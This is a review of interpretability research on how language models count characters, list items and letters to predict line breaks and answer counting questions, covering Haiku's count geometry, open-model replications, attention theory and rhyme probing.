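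cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T),

where ε is the offset set by the rotation. This score is highest when exactly ε characters are left, whatever the width, so one set of weights works for narrow and wide lines alike.

A single circle would still separate counts poorly. With T = 150, a difference of 5 characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98. With T = 30, the same difference lowers it to 0.5, but counts 30 characters apart become indistinguishable. Combining circles with different periods can give a sharp peak without this confusion, and six dimensions have room for three circles. Haiku's curve comes close to such a combination. Gurnee's team found that waves of this kind captured at most 10 per cent less of the curve's variation than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

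The curve also has ripples: as the difference between two counts grows, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then partly recovers. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation that involved no language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The ripples probably result simply from fitting many ordered values into a few dimensions.

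This geometry also helps explain why the computation is spread over several heads. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

### Aligning the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of a finished line at the line break that ends it. The heads that compute this width are partly different from those that keep the running count, likely in part because the current token is itself a line break, so attending to the previous break needs some modification. It is unclear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It could use the longest, or an average weighted toward recent lines.

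The comparison takes place in attention heads that Gurnee's team call boundary heads. They trained one set of probes for the current count and another for the line width, then measured how similar the two sets were. In the residual stream, the best match for a count of 60 is a width of 60, but the similarity is only about 0.25. When they passed both sets through the weights that a boundary head uses to decide where to attend, the similarity rose to almost 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

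A single boundary head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same at two different distances from the limit. One head responded similarly with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with its own offset, and where one head's output hardly changes, another's changes quickly. The sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the distances evenly spaced along it. The smaller range of distances probably explains why two dimensions are enough here, while the running count needs six.

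### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, at about 90 per cent of its depth, Haiku has a representation of the space left and another of the next token's length. The two lie in directions nearly at right angles, so the model can add them without mixing them up. If r is the number of characters left and l is the length of the next token, the rule is to break the line when l is greater than r. A direction along which longer tokens raise the score and more space lowers it gives a value close to

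l − r,

and a flat plane can then separate the cases that need a break from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a plane to average activity and applied it to real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. Given a random place where a break belongs and a random place where it doesn't, the plane ranks the two correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team fitted the plane using the word that actually came next, but Haiku sometimes expects a different one, so some of the remaining errors are unrelated to counting.

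In the aluminum example, the feature with the most influence on the prediction becomes active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching limit. This feature makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features do the opposite when the next word only just fits.

The model thus appears to test only one expected word. A more thorough method would add up the probabilities of all the words that are too long to fit and give the total to the line break. Gurnee's team looked for signs of this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two sets of probabilities differed too much to fit the more thorough method. We don't know how the model handles a long word made of several tokens. A plane based on the next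 token's length can't fully explain how it does so.

### Changing the count and misleading it

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by interfering with each stage. When they removed the dimensions that hold the character count from one early layer, the loss rose sharply on line breaks but hardly at all on other tokens. Removing the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line had the same effect, which is unusually selective for an ablation.

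They also changed the count directly. At the end of the aluminum example, the true count is 42. The team subtracted the average activity for that count and added the average for another count c:

a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The researchers changed the character count in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two words, shifting the count at the earlier word to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the count code was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Substituting a different amount of remaining space also changed this decision. The prompt stayed the same, including the real length of the line, so this is strong evidence that Haiku bases its decision on these dimensions.

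In another test, the team predicted an input that would mislead the model. They had noticed that in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some of the counting heads attend from a line break to the marker "@@" instead of to the previous line break. This makes sense because the marker can be a better place to start counting in a diff. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the same heads attended partly to the marker, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly.

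Almost any odd insertion might slightly disrupt a model's predictions, so Gurnee's team tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two places. The original probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it only moderately, and the break usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly symbols from code or separators, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks also tended to lower the probability more. Inserting "@@" could also cause Haiku to answer incorrectly when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter.

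Finding the mechanism was harder than testing it. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and patching and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the right quantities only after sorting the model's activity into features.

### Small open models

Haiku is neither small nor open to outside researchers. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, used models that anyone can download to repeat part of the work. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model's top prediction was a line break wherever one belonged. Because tokenizers differ, they accepted any token containing a line break.

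| Model | Breaks predicted | Best straight-line probe for position (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117M to 1.5B | 12–20% | 0.36 (one size) |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39% | – |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 61–68% | 0.85 (8B) |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% | 0.87 (9B) |
| Gemma 3 | 64–75% | 0.49 (4B) |

These figures measure only missed breaks, so they don't show how often the models end a line too early. A model that put a break after every word would score 100 per cent. The figures also understate how well the models count, because a model with a perfect count can miss a break if it expects a shorter word than the one that comes next. The test used only one line width, about twice that of a typical plain-text book or e-mail, and GPT-2 might do better on narrower lines.

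GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 20 per cent of the line breaks, while Pythia-410m, at little more than a quarter of the size, predicted 64 per cent. Where a break belonged, the GPT-2 models gave it an average probability of between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 for Pythia-410m.

Sinii and Balagansky think the main reason is training data, which is plausible. GPT-2 learned from web pages, where the text usually has line breaks only between paragraphs because the browser wraps the lines. Pythia learned from the Pile, which also includes plain-text books, e-mails, court opinions and a lot of code.

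However, the comparison can't prove it, because the two families differ in other ways too. GPT-2 was trained on about a thirtieth as much text as Pythia. They also have different tokenizers and encode a token's position differently, which could matter a good deal for a skill that depends on distance from the last line break. A proper test, which nobody appears to have done, would train the same network twice on the same text, once with the wrapped lines intact and once with them joined into paragraphs.

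Comparisons within a model family are more reliable. The Pythia models shared their training text, so differences in data can't explain the rise from 36 to 64 per cent between 160 and 410 million parameters. Some of the rise could still be luck, since Sinii and Balagansky report only one figure for each size, but testing the Pythia runs with other seeds could show whether it was. In GPT-2, a thirteenfold increase in size raised the score by only about 7 percentage points. More parameters seem to help only when some other condition is met, and the obvious candidate is suitable training text.

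### A readable position and a missed break

Pythia-160m misses nearly two-thirds of the breaks, yet a probe can read the position in the line slightly more accurately from its activity than from Pythia-410m's. Something this probe doesn't measure must therefore explain at least part of the difference between the two models. The smaller model might be worse at inferring the line width, comparing it with the count, or anticipating the next word. It might also make little use of the position it encodes. Sinii and Balagansky studied the small models only with probes, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

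An R² of 0.74 is also less impressive than it sounds. If the positions are spread evenly from 0 to 149, their standard deviation is about 43 characters, so a probe with this score has a typical error of

43 × √(1 − 0.74) ≈ 22 characters,

which is several words. That would be far too coarse for deciding whether the next word fits.

The probe may, however, underrate the model, because it fits a straight line, while the model's code for the character count is curved. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored only 0.49 on the probe, but every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least about 64 per cent of the line breaks. A low score on this kind of probe is therefore weak evidence that a model can't keep count.

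The open models represent position much as Haiku does, but not identically. In the stronger models, average activity follows a smooth curve in order of position, and three dimensions capture at least 94 per cent of the variation. In GPT-2, three dimensions capture 79 per cent, and the curve is much less regular. Position is also easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku, typically around layer 6. These results don't establish that small models have the same counting heads or boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of the features involved in one line break for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but nobody appears to have traced the whole path from token lengths to the break in GPT-2 or Pythia.

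### How the count code forms during training

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* tracks how the code for the character count developed in a small transformer trained only to predict line breaks in artificial fixed-width text. The network's predictions improved abruptly, becoming accurate at the same time as an ordered curve for the character count took shape.

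Chaudhari also removed the count dimensions at different points in training. Early on, this made no difference, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the curve approached its final shape. The network therefore came to depend on the code as it formed.

Chaudhari describes the sudden improvement as an escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls along a few. Two signs of this were that the changes to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions and that the loss surface briefly curved downwards along one direction. Starting the network with smaller random weights delayed the improvement.

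The setting is much simpler than ordinary text. The line width is fixed, so the network doesn't have to infer it from earlier lines, and it doesn't have to learn other skills with the same parameters. The experiment shows that learning to predict line breaks is enough to produce an ordered count code, though a language model might acquire the skill more gradually. Pythia's published snapshots would allow the same test on a real language model.

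### Lines longer than about 150 characters

In three larger open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B), Sinii and Balagansky found that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which is suspiciously close to the width of the lines they used. The models might really track position in a cycle of this length, but any smooth curve might also appear to turn about once over whatever range the researchers plot.

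Longer lines can help separate the two explanations. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, compared activity in Llama-3.1-8B with an ideal helix that turns once every 155 characters. For counts from 20 to 150, the helix explained 69 per cent of the variation in the three directions they used to represent it. For counts from 20 to 300, it explained only 18 per cent, because the activity did not go round a second time. This is evidence against a clock that keeps turning. But they had found the three directions using lines of 150 characters, so the model might represent longer counts in other directions.

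The model also predicts line breaks less accurately when lines are long or when it has seen few earlier lines. Across widths of up to 300 characters, its first predicted break was off by 13.5 characters on average. Long lines are probably rare in training text, which could explain both the irregular code and the errors.

The helix is only an approximate description, even on shorter lines. Removing the three main dimensions of the average count vectors raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. But removing the three directions of the ideal helix did little harm at widths up to 150. Llama clearly uses a count code, but it doesn't seem to rely on the directions that make the code look most like a helix.

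Todd and colleagues then tested whether a cleaner representation of the count would improve Llama's predictions. They added a small set of weights and trained them to bring the model's activity closer to the ideal helix, without scoring the tokens it predicted. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. When they instead trained the weights to make the count readable along a straight line, the error was 7.9, so most of the benefit apparently came from making the count clearer, whatever its shape.

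Copying only the tidier helix coordinates into the original model barely reduced its error, from 13.5 to 12.9, so the improvement from training towards the helix must also have involved changes to other activity that matters for line breaks.

### Other ordered quantities

Models track many quantities besides line length, and they represent some of them in similar ways. In Haiku, the row and column numbers of a table lie on rippled curves much like the one for character counts. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B arranges digits, months and size adjectives ("tiny" to "gigantic") in order, each group in its own set of dimensions, with no single direction for order in general.

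Other quantities fit the pattern less well. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined four kinds of ordered information in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The average vectors for table column and bracket nesting depth varied mostly along one dimension, those for code indentation along two or three, and those for the size of a number, measured in powers of ten, along four or five. The vectors for number size also followed no clear order.

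The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for depth 0 was distinct while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the main dimension may mainly separate "outside any brackets" from "inside". The probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time on the tokens used to train them, but only 53 to 57 per cent on new ones. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the cleanest codes arise when a token itself reveals the value. This fits poorly with their own examples, because the same bracket can occur at any depth and the same vertical bar can mark any column.

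They also swapped the main dimensions between tokens with different values, which lowered the probes' accuracy far more than swapping random dimensions did. This confirms that the main dimensions hold the information. The test measured only the probes, not the models' predictions, so it is still unclear whether the models use this information when they write.

There is better causal evidence for a mechanism like Haiku's in a much larger model, the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences with a set number of words, such as ten, that ended in a given word. Three attention heads in one layer drew on the requested length, and their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached it. These heads signal when to stop, which is a different task from stating a total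 on request.

The same heads work when the target length is only implied. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activity at the marks that closed the first two strings with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing marks therefore hold the target length, as line breaks hold the line width in Haiku. In two of the three heads, the curves for the current position and the target also lined up, so that the best match came roughly where position and target were equal.

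To find other uses, Dunefsky's team searched 10,000 samples of the Pile for places where the heads' output resembled the end of one of the planned sentences. They found such output near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, and the cells of tables drawn with plain characters. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the evidence that the heads matter there is weaker than for the random strings. Still, the range of cases suggests how training could support such a mechanism, since knowing how much space is left helps predict the next token in many kinds of text besides wrapped lines.

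## Counting the items in a list

To answer a question such as "How many words are in this list?", a model needs an exact count and has to output it as a particular number token. It can place most line breaks correctly with only an approximate count. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the character count is typically still off by 5 after the first two layers, but this does no harm when the next word would exceed the limit by more than that. Haiku also compares its count with a stored width and never has to output the number.

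Small models often miscount even short lists. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* reports how five instruction-tuned models answered when asked how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten words. The table gives answers from this test.

| Model | Ten apples, with spaces (correct: 10) | Ten apples, with commas (correct: 10) | Nine apples and a banana, with spaces (correct: 9) |
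|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Each model gave the same answer every time, so the errors were not random. Adding commas corrected two of the three models that miscounted ten apples. The smallest Llama still miscounted the apples with commas, but it correctly counted ten repetitions of the digit "1". A general counting method would not depend on punctuation or on which item is repeated.

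Larger models can count longer lists before they fail. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 205 models on strings of identical items and measured each model's limit, the length up to which it usually gave the exact number. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the limit, accuracy collapsed, typically within a tenth of that length. The limit also depended on the format. One leading model could count up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs.

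### How attention can hold a count

An attention head outputs an average, which doesn't show how many items went into it. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, point out that writing a list twice doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged, unless the model has information about position. A head can avoid this problem by including one fixed token in the average, such as the first token of the text.

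Suppose a head gives the same score s to the first token and to each of c matching items, and a score of 0 to m other tokens. The first token's share of the attention is

e^s / ((1 + c)e^s + m) = 1 / (1 + c + m e^−s).

If s is large, this is close to 1/(1 + c), so the share encodes the count. It is 0.25 for three items and 0.20 for four, but 0.0196 for fifty and 0.0192 for fifty-one. The shares for c and c + 1 items differ by 1/((1 + c)(2 + c)), so the step from 50 to 51 is about 130 times smaller than the step from 3 to 4.

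The m other tokens also add m e^−s to the apparent count. With s = 5, a hundred of them add 0.67, enough to round the answer up to the next whole number. To keep this error small, the score s has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

Yehudai and colleagues analysed a similar scheme in which the share is 1/c and an MLP has to turn it back into c. The MLP builds this curve from straight pieces, and they proved that the number of neurons it needs grows in proportion to the length of the longest list.

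A head can remove most of the curvature by attending much more strongly to the first token than to the items. With c items, if the first token gets γ times the attention weight of one item, its share of the attention is γ/(γ + c).

| Change in count | Drop in the first token's share, γ = 1 | Drop in the first token's share, γ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.0500 | 0.00020 |
| 50 to 51 | 0.0004 | 0.00020 |

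With γ = 5,000, the steps are nearly equal, and multiplying the items' combined share by 5,000 gives an estimate of the count. The estimate for 50 items is 49.505, which rounds correctly, but the estimate for 51 is 50.485, which rounds to 50. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) proved that γ has to grow roughly as L², where L is the longest list the head must count. A later component has to magnify the tiny steps by a similar factor.

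Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in a transformer, reduces the magnification needed when it comes after attention. It moves the counts from a straight segment onto an arc. The start of the arc is nearly straight, so the magnification needs to grow only as L^(3/2). For L = 50, ignoring constant factors, that is about 350 instead of 2,500. If the model also learns a scaling factor, two vectors can share the magnification, and the largest weight vector needs to grow only as L^(3/4), compared with L without normalisation.

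Normalisation before attention can impose a hard limit on how long a list the model can count. It fixes the magnitude of the token vectors, which restricts how strongly a head can favour the first token, so beyond some list length no setting of the weights lets the model count correctly. A learned scaling factor removes this limit. GPT-2 normalises before attention but has learned scaling factors.

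These drawbacks apply when the model has to produce the count as a quantity. A language model instead chooses among number tokens, each with its own output vector, so the counts have to be in the right order but don't have to be evenly spaced. Shaffy and colleagues proved that the weights can then stay bounded at any list length, but the margin between the right number and its neighbours shrinks as lists get longer. In the models they trained, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ for lists of up to 100 items to 10⁻⁶ for lists of up to 1,000. They also found that high counts are closer together than low ones in Qwen3-4B. Because they cover one attention head with no MLP, the proofs only suggest what may happen in a full model.

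### Limits of width, depth and training

A transformer could also count by giving every token in the vocabulary its own dimension. A head that attends evenly to a list would then output a histogram, from which an MLP could read the count of any item. Yehudai and colleagues proved that this works perfectly if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. If there are at least twice as many tokens as dimensions, the tokens' vectors overlap, and the worst-case error grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length. GPT-2 Small falls in this second case, with 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens.

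The tests used small transformers of 16 to 64 dimensions and sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. Errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew past the number of dimensions, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Adding layers and attention heads only delayed the decline.

Yehudai's team also derived a general bound for deep transformers. For some list of N copies of one token, followed by a token to be counted, the error is at least

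N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1),

where m is now the size of the vocabulary, d is the number of dimensions, R is the maximum length of a token vector, and K limits how much the network can amplify small differences. With GPT-2 Small's vocabulary and dimensions, the last term is about 70KR. Even if K and R were both 1, the bound would say nothing about lists shorter than about 140 items, and K is probably far larger in a 12-layer network. The bound therefore can't explain why a model miscounts ten apples.

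*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another count. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained GPT-2-style transformers with up to four layers to give the running count of a repeated letter. The training sequences contained at most 50 letters, but the models also learned to recite the numbers up to 100. With three of five ways of encoding position, the models counted perfectly up to 50 and got nothing right from 51 to 100. A model can therefore recite 51 after 50 and still fail to count a 51st item, so the successor heads described earlier are not enough for counting.

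The models did much better on long lists of one letter if they had also been trained to count a different letter up to 100. The four-layer versions then scored between 69 and 100 per cent on the new lengths, depending on how they encoded position. In a harder test, the training data included all the number tokens, because some counts started above 1, but no list had more than 50 items. One four-layer model reached 99 per cent on lists up to twice the training length, but failed on lists four times the training length. These are the best results from five seeds.

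Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running state, solved nearly all of these tasks with a single layer. Each transformer layer processes all the tokens in parallel. If a transformer counted by adding one to the total at the previous item, each addition would need another layer, so a model with N layers could make only about N additions. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) describes this limit. The limit does not apply to a head that collects all the items at once.

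Yehudai and colleagues asked four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to state the number of items in a list immediately. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5 Mini did far better, though they also made more errors on longer lists. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen and Phi having been trained on more code, mathematics and artificial logic problems, but the models also differ in other ways.

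### When the count doesn't reach the answer

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have formed a correct count, or it may have formed one and not used it. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues for the second explanation, using Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was a passage that mentioned cats and other animals, followed by a question about the number of cats. Probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99.

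To score a digit, a model takes the dot product of the final residual stream and the digit's output vector. A count represented at right angles to all the digit vectors has no direct effect on their scores. Garcia measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions and the number vectors. It was at most 0.032, and the average was no higher than chance. For a probe that predicted the token the model was about to write, the similarity was 0.115.

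Next-word training may explain this. It pulls the output vector for "3" towards the typical state of the residual stream just before a "3". In ordinary text, "3" usually appears in dates, ordinals and numbered lists rather than in answers to counting questions. When Garcia trained the digit vectors on sums, their overlap with the count hardly changed. Training them on counting questions raised the overlap from 0.007 to 0.028.

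Garcia then retrained only the nine vectors for the digits 1 to 9 in Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy when the model had to choose one of these digits.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Letters in a word | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% |

This repair failed when the model could write any token. Its accuracy on animals was 7 per cent before the repair and zero afterwards. Fine-tuning a small set of weights in the attention layers worked better. Qwen3-8B answered 83 per cent of a mixture of counting and addition questions correctly in free text after this fine-tuning, which trained 7.67 million parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the model. In Pythia-410M, the clearest example of next-word training here, retraining the digit vectors raised accuracy only from about 10 to 31 per cent.

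The small overlap between the count and the digits can't be the whole explanation. On more natural prompts, such as "In the park, I saw", Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7 per cent of the time without any repair, although the overlap was just as small. A probe finds one direction from which the count can be read, and the model may use others. Fine-tuning on counting questions may also have taught the model to count better, rather than to use a count it already had.

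The model also doesn't seem to represent counts the same way in all prompts. The directions for natural and artificial prompts barely overlapped (0.11), and digit vectors trained on natural prompts didn't improve accuracy on artificial ones.

The repeated-token study points to a different obstacle, a late MLP that pushes the answer towards a fixed wrong number. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the leading number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it, for every list length tested from 8 to 15 apples. But removing this MLP never corrected a wrong answer. With ten apples the answer was still 8, and with twelve it changed from 8 to 16. In the 3-billion-parameter model, replacing a late MLP's output with an average changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. These MLPs contribute to the errors, but they don't seem to be overriding a correct answer.

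The study's probe evidence is also weaker than its high scores suggest. The probe for repeated words used only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples, and each extra apple made the prompt longer, so the probe could have been measuring prompt length. That would also fit the models' failure to detect a banana among the apples.

*A minimal probe* separates count from length by mixing the target items with others. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the directions that probes used to read count and length were nearly perpendicular. Yet the models answered only 10 to 48 per cent of these counting questions correctly, and the probe gave the exact count more often than the model did in only three of the six.

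The interventions also gave mixed results. Shifting the count code at every item's position changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the six models and had no effect in the other three. In another test on three models, the researchers replaced all the activity at the last 8 to 12 items, from an early layer upwards, with activity from a list of a different length. The model then continued exactly from the other list's count in 26 of 51 cases. This is better evidence of a working count than any probe score, but the test replaced far more than one readable direction.

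### Different models make different mistakes

Models miscount the same lists in different ways, which suggests that no single bottleneck causes all miscounting. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common English words, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5 per cent of eleven-item lists, for which it tended to answer 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was nearly always too low. OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few mid-range numbers.

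Long or unusual tokens were not the cause. Lists of random strings used about four times as many tokens as lists of common words, but all seven models did better on them, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The random strings were easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Some of the bias towards even numbers comes from the first stage of training. The base version of Qwen2.5 32B was already 47 points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones, and instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. OLMo's bias became clear only in later training. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a pattern in OLMo's training data that would explain its bias towards certain numbers and found none.

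They also tried to correct the Qwen models' odd-number errors by reversing and halving the output of a late MLP. This fixed 20 to 25 per cent of the errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. In the larger Qwen model, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

### Does the model know the count?

When these models answered wrongly, Ait Hou's probes still recovered the right count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained probes on Qwen2.5 32B's activity for lists of 3 to 10 items and tested them on lists of 11 to 15. These probes' predictions averaged about 10 at every length, and none was right after rounding. The count that probes can read is therefore not a tally that keeps rising with the length of the list. Recovering it may not mean that the model knows how many items there are and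 fails to report the number.

A high R² can also hide errors that matter for counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid short records in a long text and used a probe to read how many had appeared so far. For Qwen3-8B, R² was 0.91. If the counts were evenly spread from 1 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.87, the typical error would be

2.87 × √(1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.86.

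With normally distributed errors of that size, rounding would give the right count only about 44 per cent of the time. A classifier that matched each state to the count with the nearest average state was right 46 per cent of the time. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction did not reliably raise or lower the model's answer.

The probes show that many models carry information about quantity that their answers don't reflect. Before saying that a model knows the count, we would also want evidence that this information is exact, works across formats, and changes the answer when researchers alter it. The evidence so far meets these conditions only partly, and only for some models. A model may not use information that a probe can read, and some of the information here may be too imprecise to use.

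### Letters in a word

To count letters, a model must also recover them from inside tokens, and a token's first letter is the easiest to recover. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, reads "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", so it has to combine information from the last two tokens to count the r's. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested it on counting the r's in 7,790 words and found frequent errors.

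*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) finds that most errors involve letters that occur more than once. A model may miss the second r in "berry", or it may find all the letters but fail to add them up. It may also favour 0 and 1 because they are the right answers for most letters in most words. The study concludes that counting is the main difficulty and that tokenisation doesn't play a fundamental role. That probably understates the effect of tokenisation, since Sims and colleagues improved letter counting by splitting tokens at random during training.

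By November 2025, leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but they still made errors with misspelled and made-up words. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples of these errors, along with signs that developers had trained models on the strawberry question itself. A right answer to that question is therefore poor evidence of a general skill.

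### What writing out the steps changes

Models count much better if they list the items before answering. When Ait Hou and colleagues required this, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B counted 97 to 100 per cent of lists correctly. Once a model has written "7", that number is part of its input, so the model only has to find the next item and write the next number. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues from theory that written steps let a transformer update a count repeatedly, while its layers allow only a fixed number of updates before each token.

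Shan and colleagues compared immediate answers with written reasoning in 12 pairs of models or settings. When models answered immediately about texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, median accuracy was 100 per cent with three records, 30 per cent with ten and zero with twenty. Across all the lengths and counts tested, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

When a model answers immediately, certain attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once. Disabling 32 of these heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answers by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true count, compared with 4.0 per cent for random heads in the same layers. During written reasoning, other heads attend mainly to the next record to be listed. The internal states at successive steps are also much easier to tell apart, and the classifier identified the current count 98 per cent of the time.

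Shan's team trained small transformers from scratch on ordinary next-token prediction, and the models reproduced the main features of both methods. The training text included written steps for one method but not the other.

Errors can still build up over many steps, as they do over the letters of an acronym. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right for 20 records is 82 per cent when each step has a 1 per cent failure rate, and 36 per cent when the rate is 5 per cent.

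Written steps help less when the items are identical, because nothing ties a written number to a particular item. *A minimal probe* tested 77 models on such strings with reasoning on and off. The median change in how far they could count was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Small models can also insert items that aren't in the list as they count. This is partly why Gemma 2 still got much worse on longer lists when Yehudai and colleagues had it count step by step.

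## Rhyme and metre: knowing how words sound

Counting the letters in "tough" is hard for a language model, but the letters are at least in its training text. The text doesn't include the sound of the word, and English spelling is a poor guide to it. For example, "though", "through" and "tough" all end in "ough" but rhyme with "go", "too" and "stuff".

Text contains traces of pronunciation. In rhymed verse, a line ending in "tough" often has a partner ending in "stuff" or "enough", so a model that groups these words predicts verse better. People misspell by ear, writing "thru" for "through" and "nite" for "night". Many puns depend on two words sounding alike. The choice between "a" and "an" shows whether the next word begins with a vowel sound, as in "a house" and "an hour". Dictionaries give pronunciations directly. In *PhonologyBench*, Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024) mention online dictionaries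 as a possible reason why chat models transcribe the sounds of common words better than those of rare ones. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, for instance, correctly transcribed 18 per cent of common words and 13 per cent of rare ones.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these sources contributes. Researchers could do this by altering the training text, as Sato and Sasano did to trace knowledge of spelling.

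### Signs of sound in GPT-2

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, gave models pairs of words and trained a linear probe on the activity at the last token to tell whether the words rhyme. They used 200 rhyming pairs that differ in their last three letters, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. They repeated the test with slashes between the letters ("n/i/g/h/t"), which forces the tokenizer to separate them. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer.

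| Model | Ordinary tokens | Separate letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 66% | 79% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 80% | 85% |
| Random vectors | about 50% | – |

GPT-2's activity therefore contains some information about rhyme, though not much. The test may understate what the model has stored, because a linear probe can't check by itself whether two separately stored vowels match. It succeeds only if the model has already compared the words.

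Spelling could also have inflated the scores. If many of the non-rhyming pairs were spelled alike, such as "cough" and "tough", a probe could do better than chance by classifying similarly spelled pairs as non-rhyming. Separating the letters with slashes would make spellings easier to compare, so the gain from the slashes may not be due entirely to sound.

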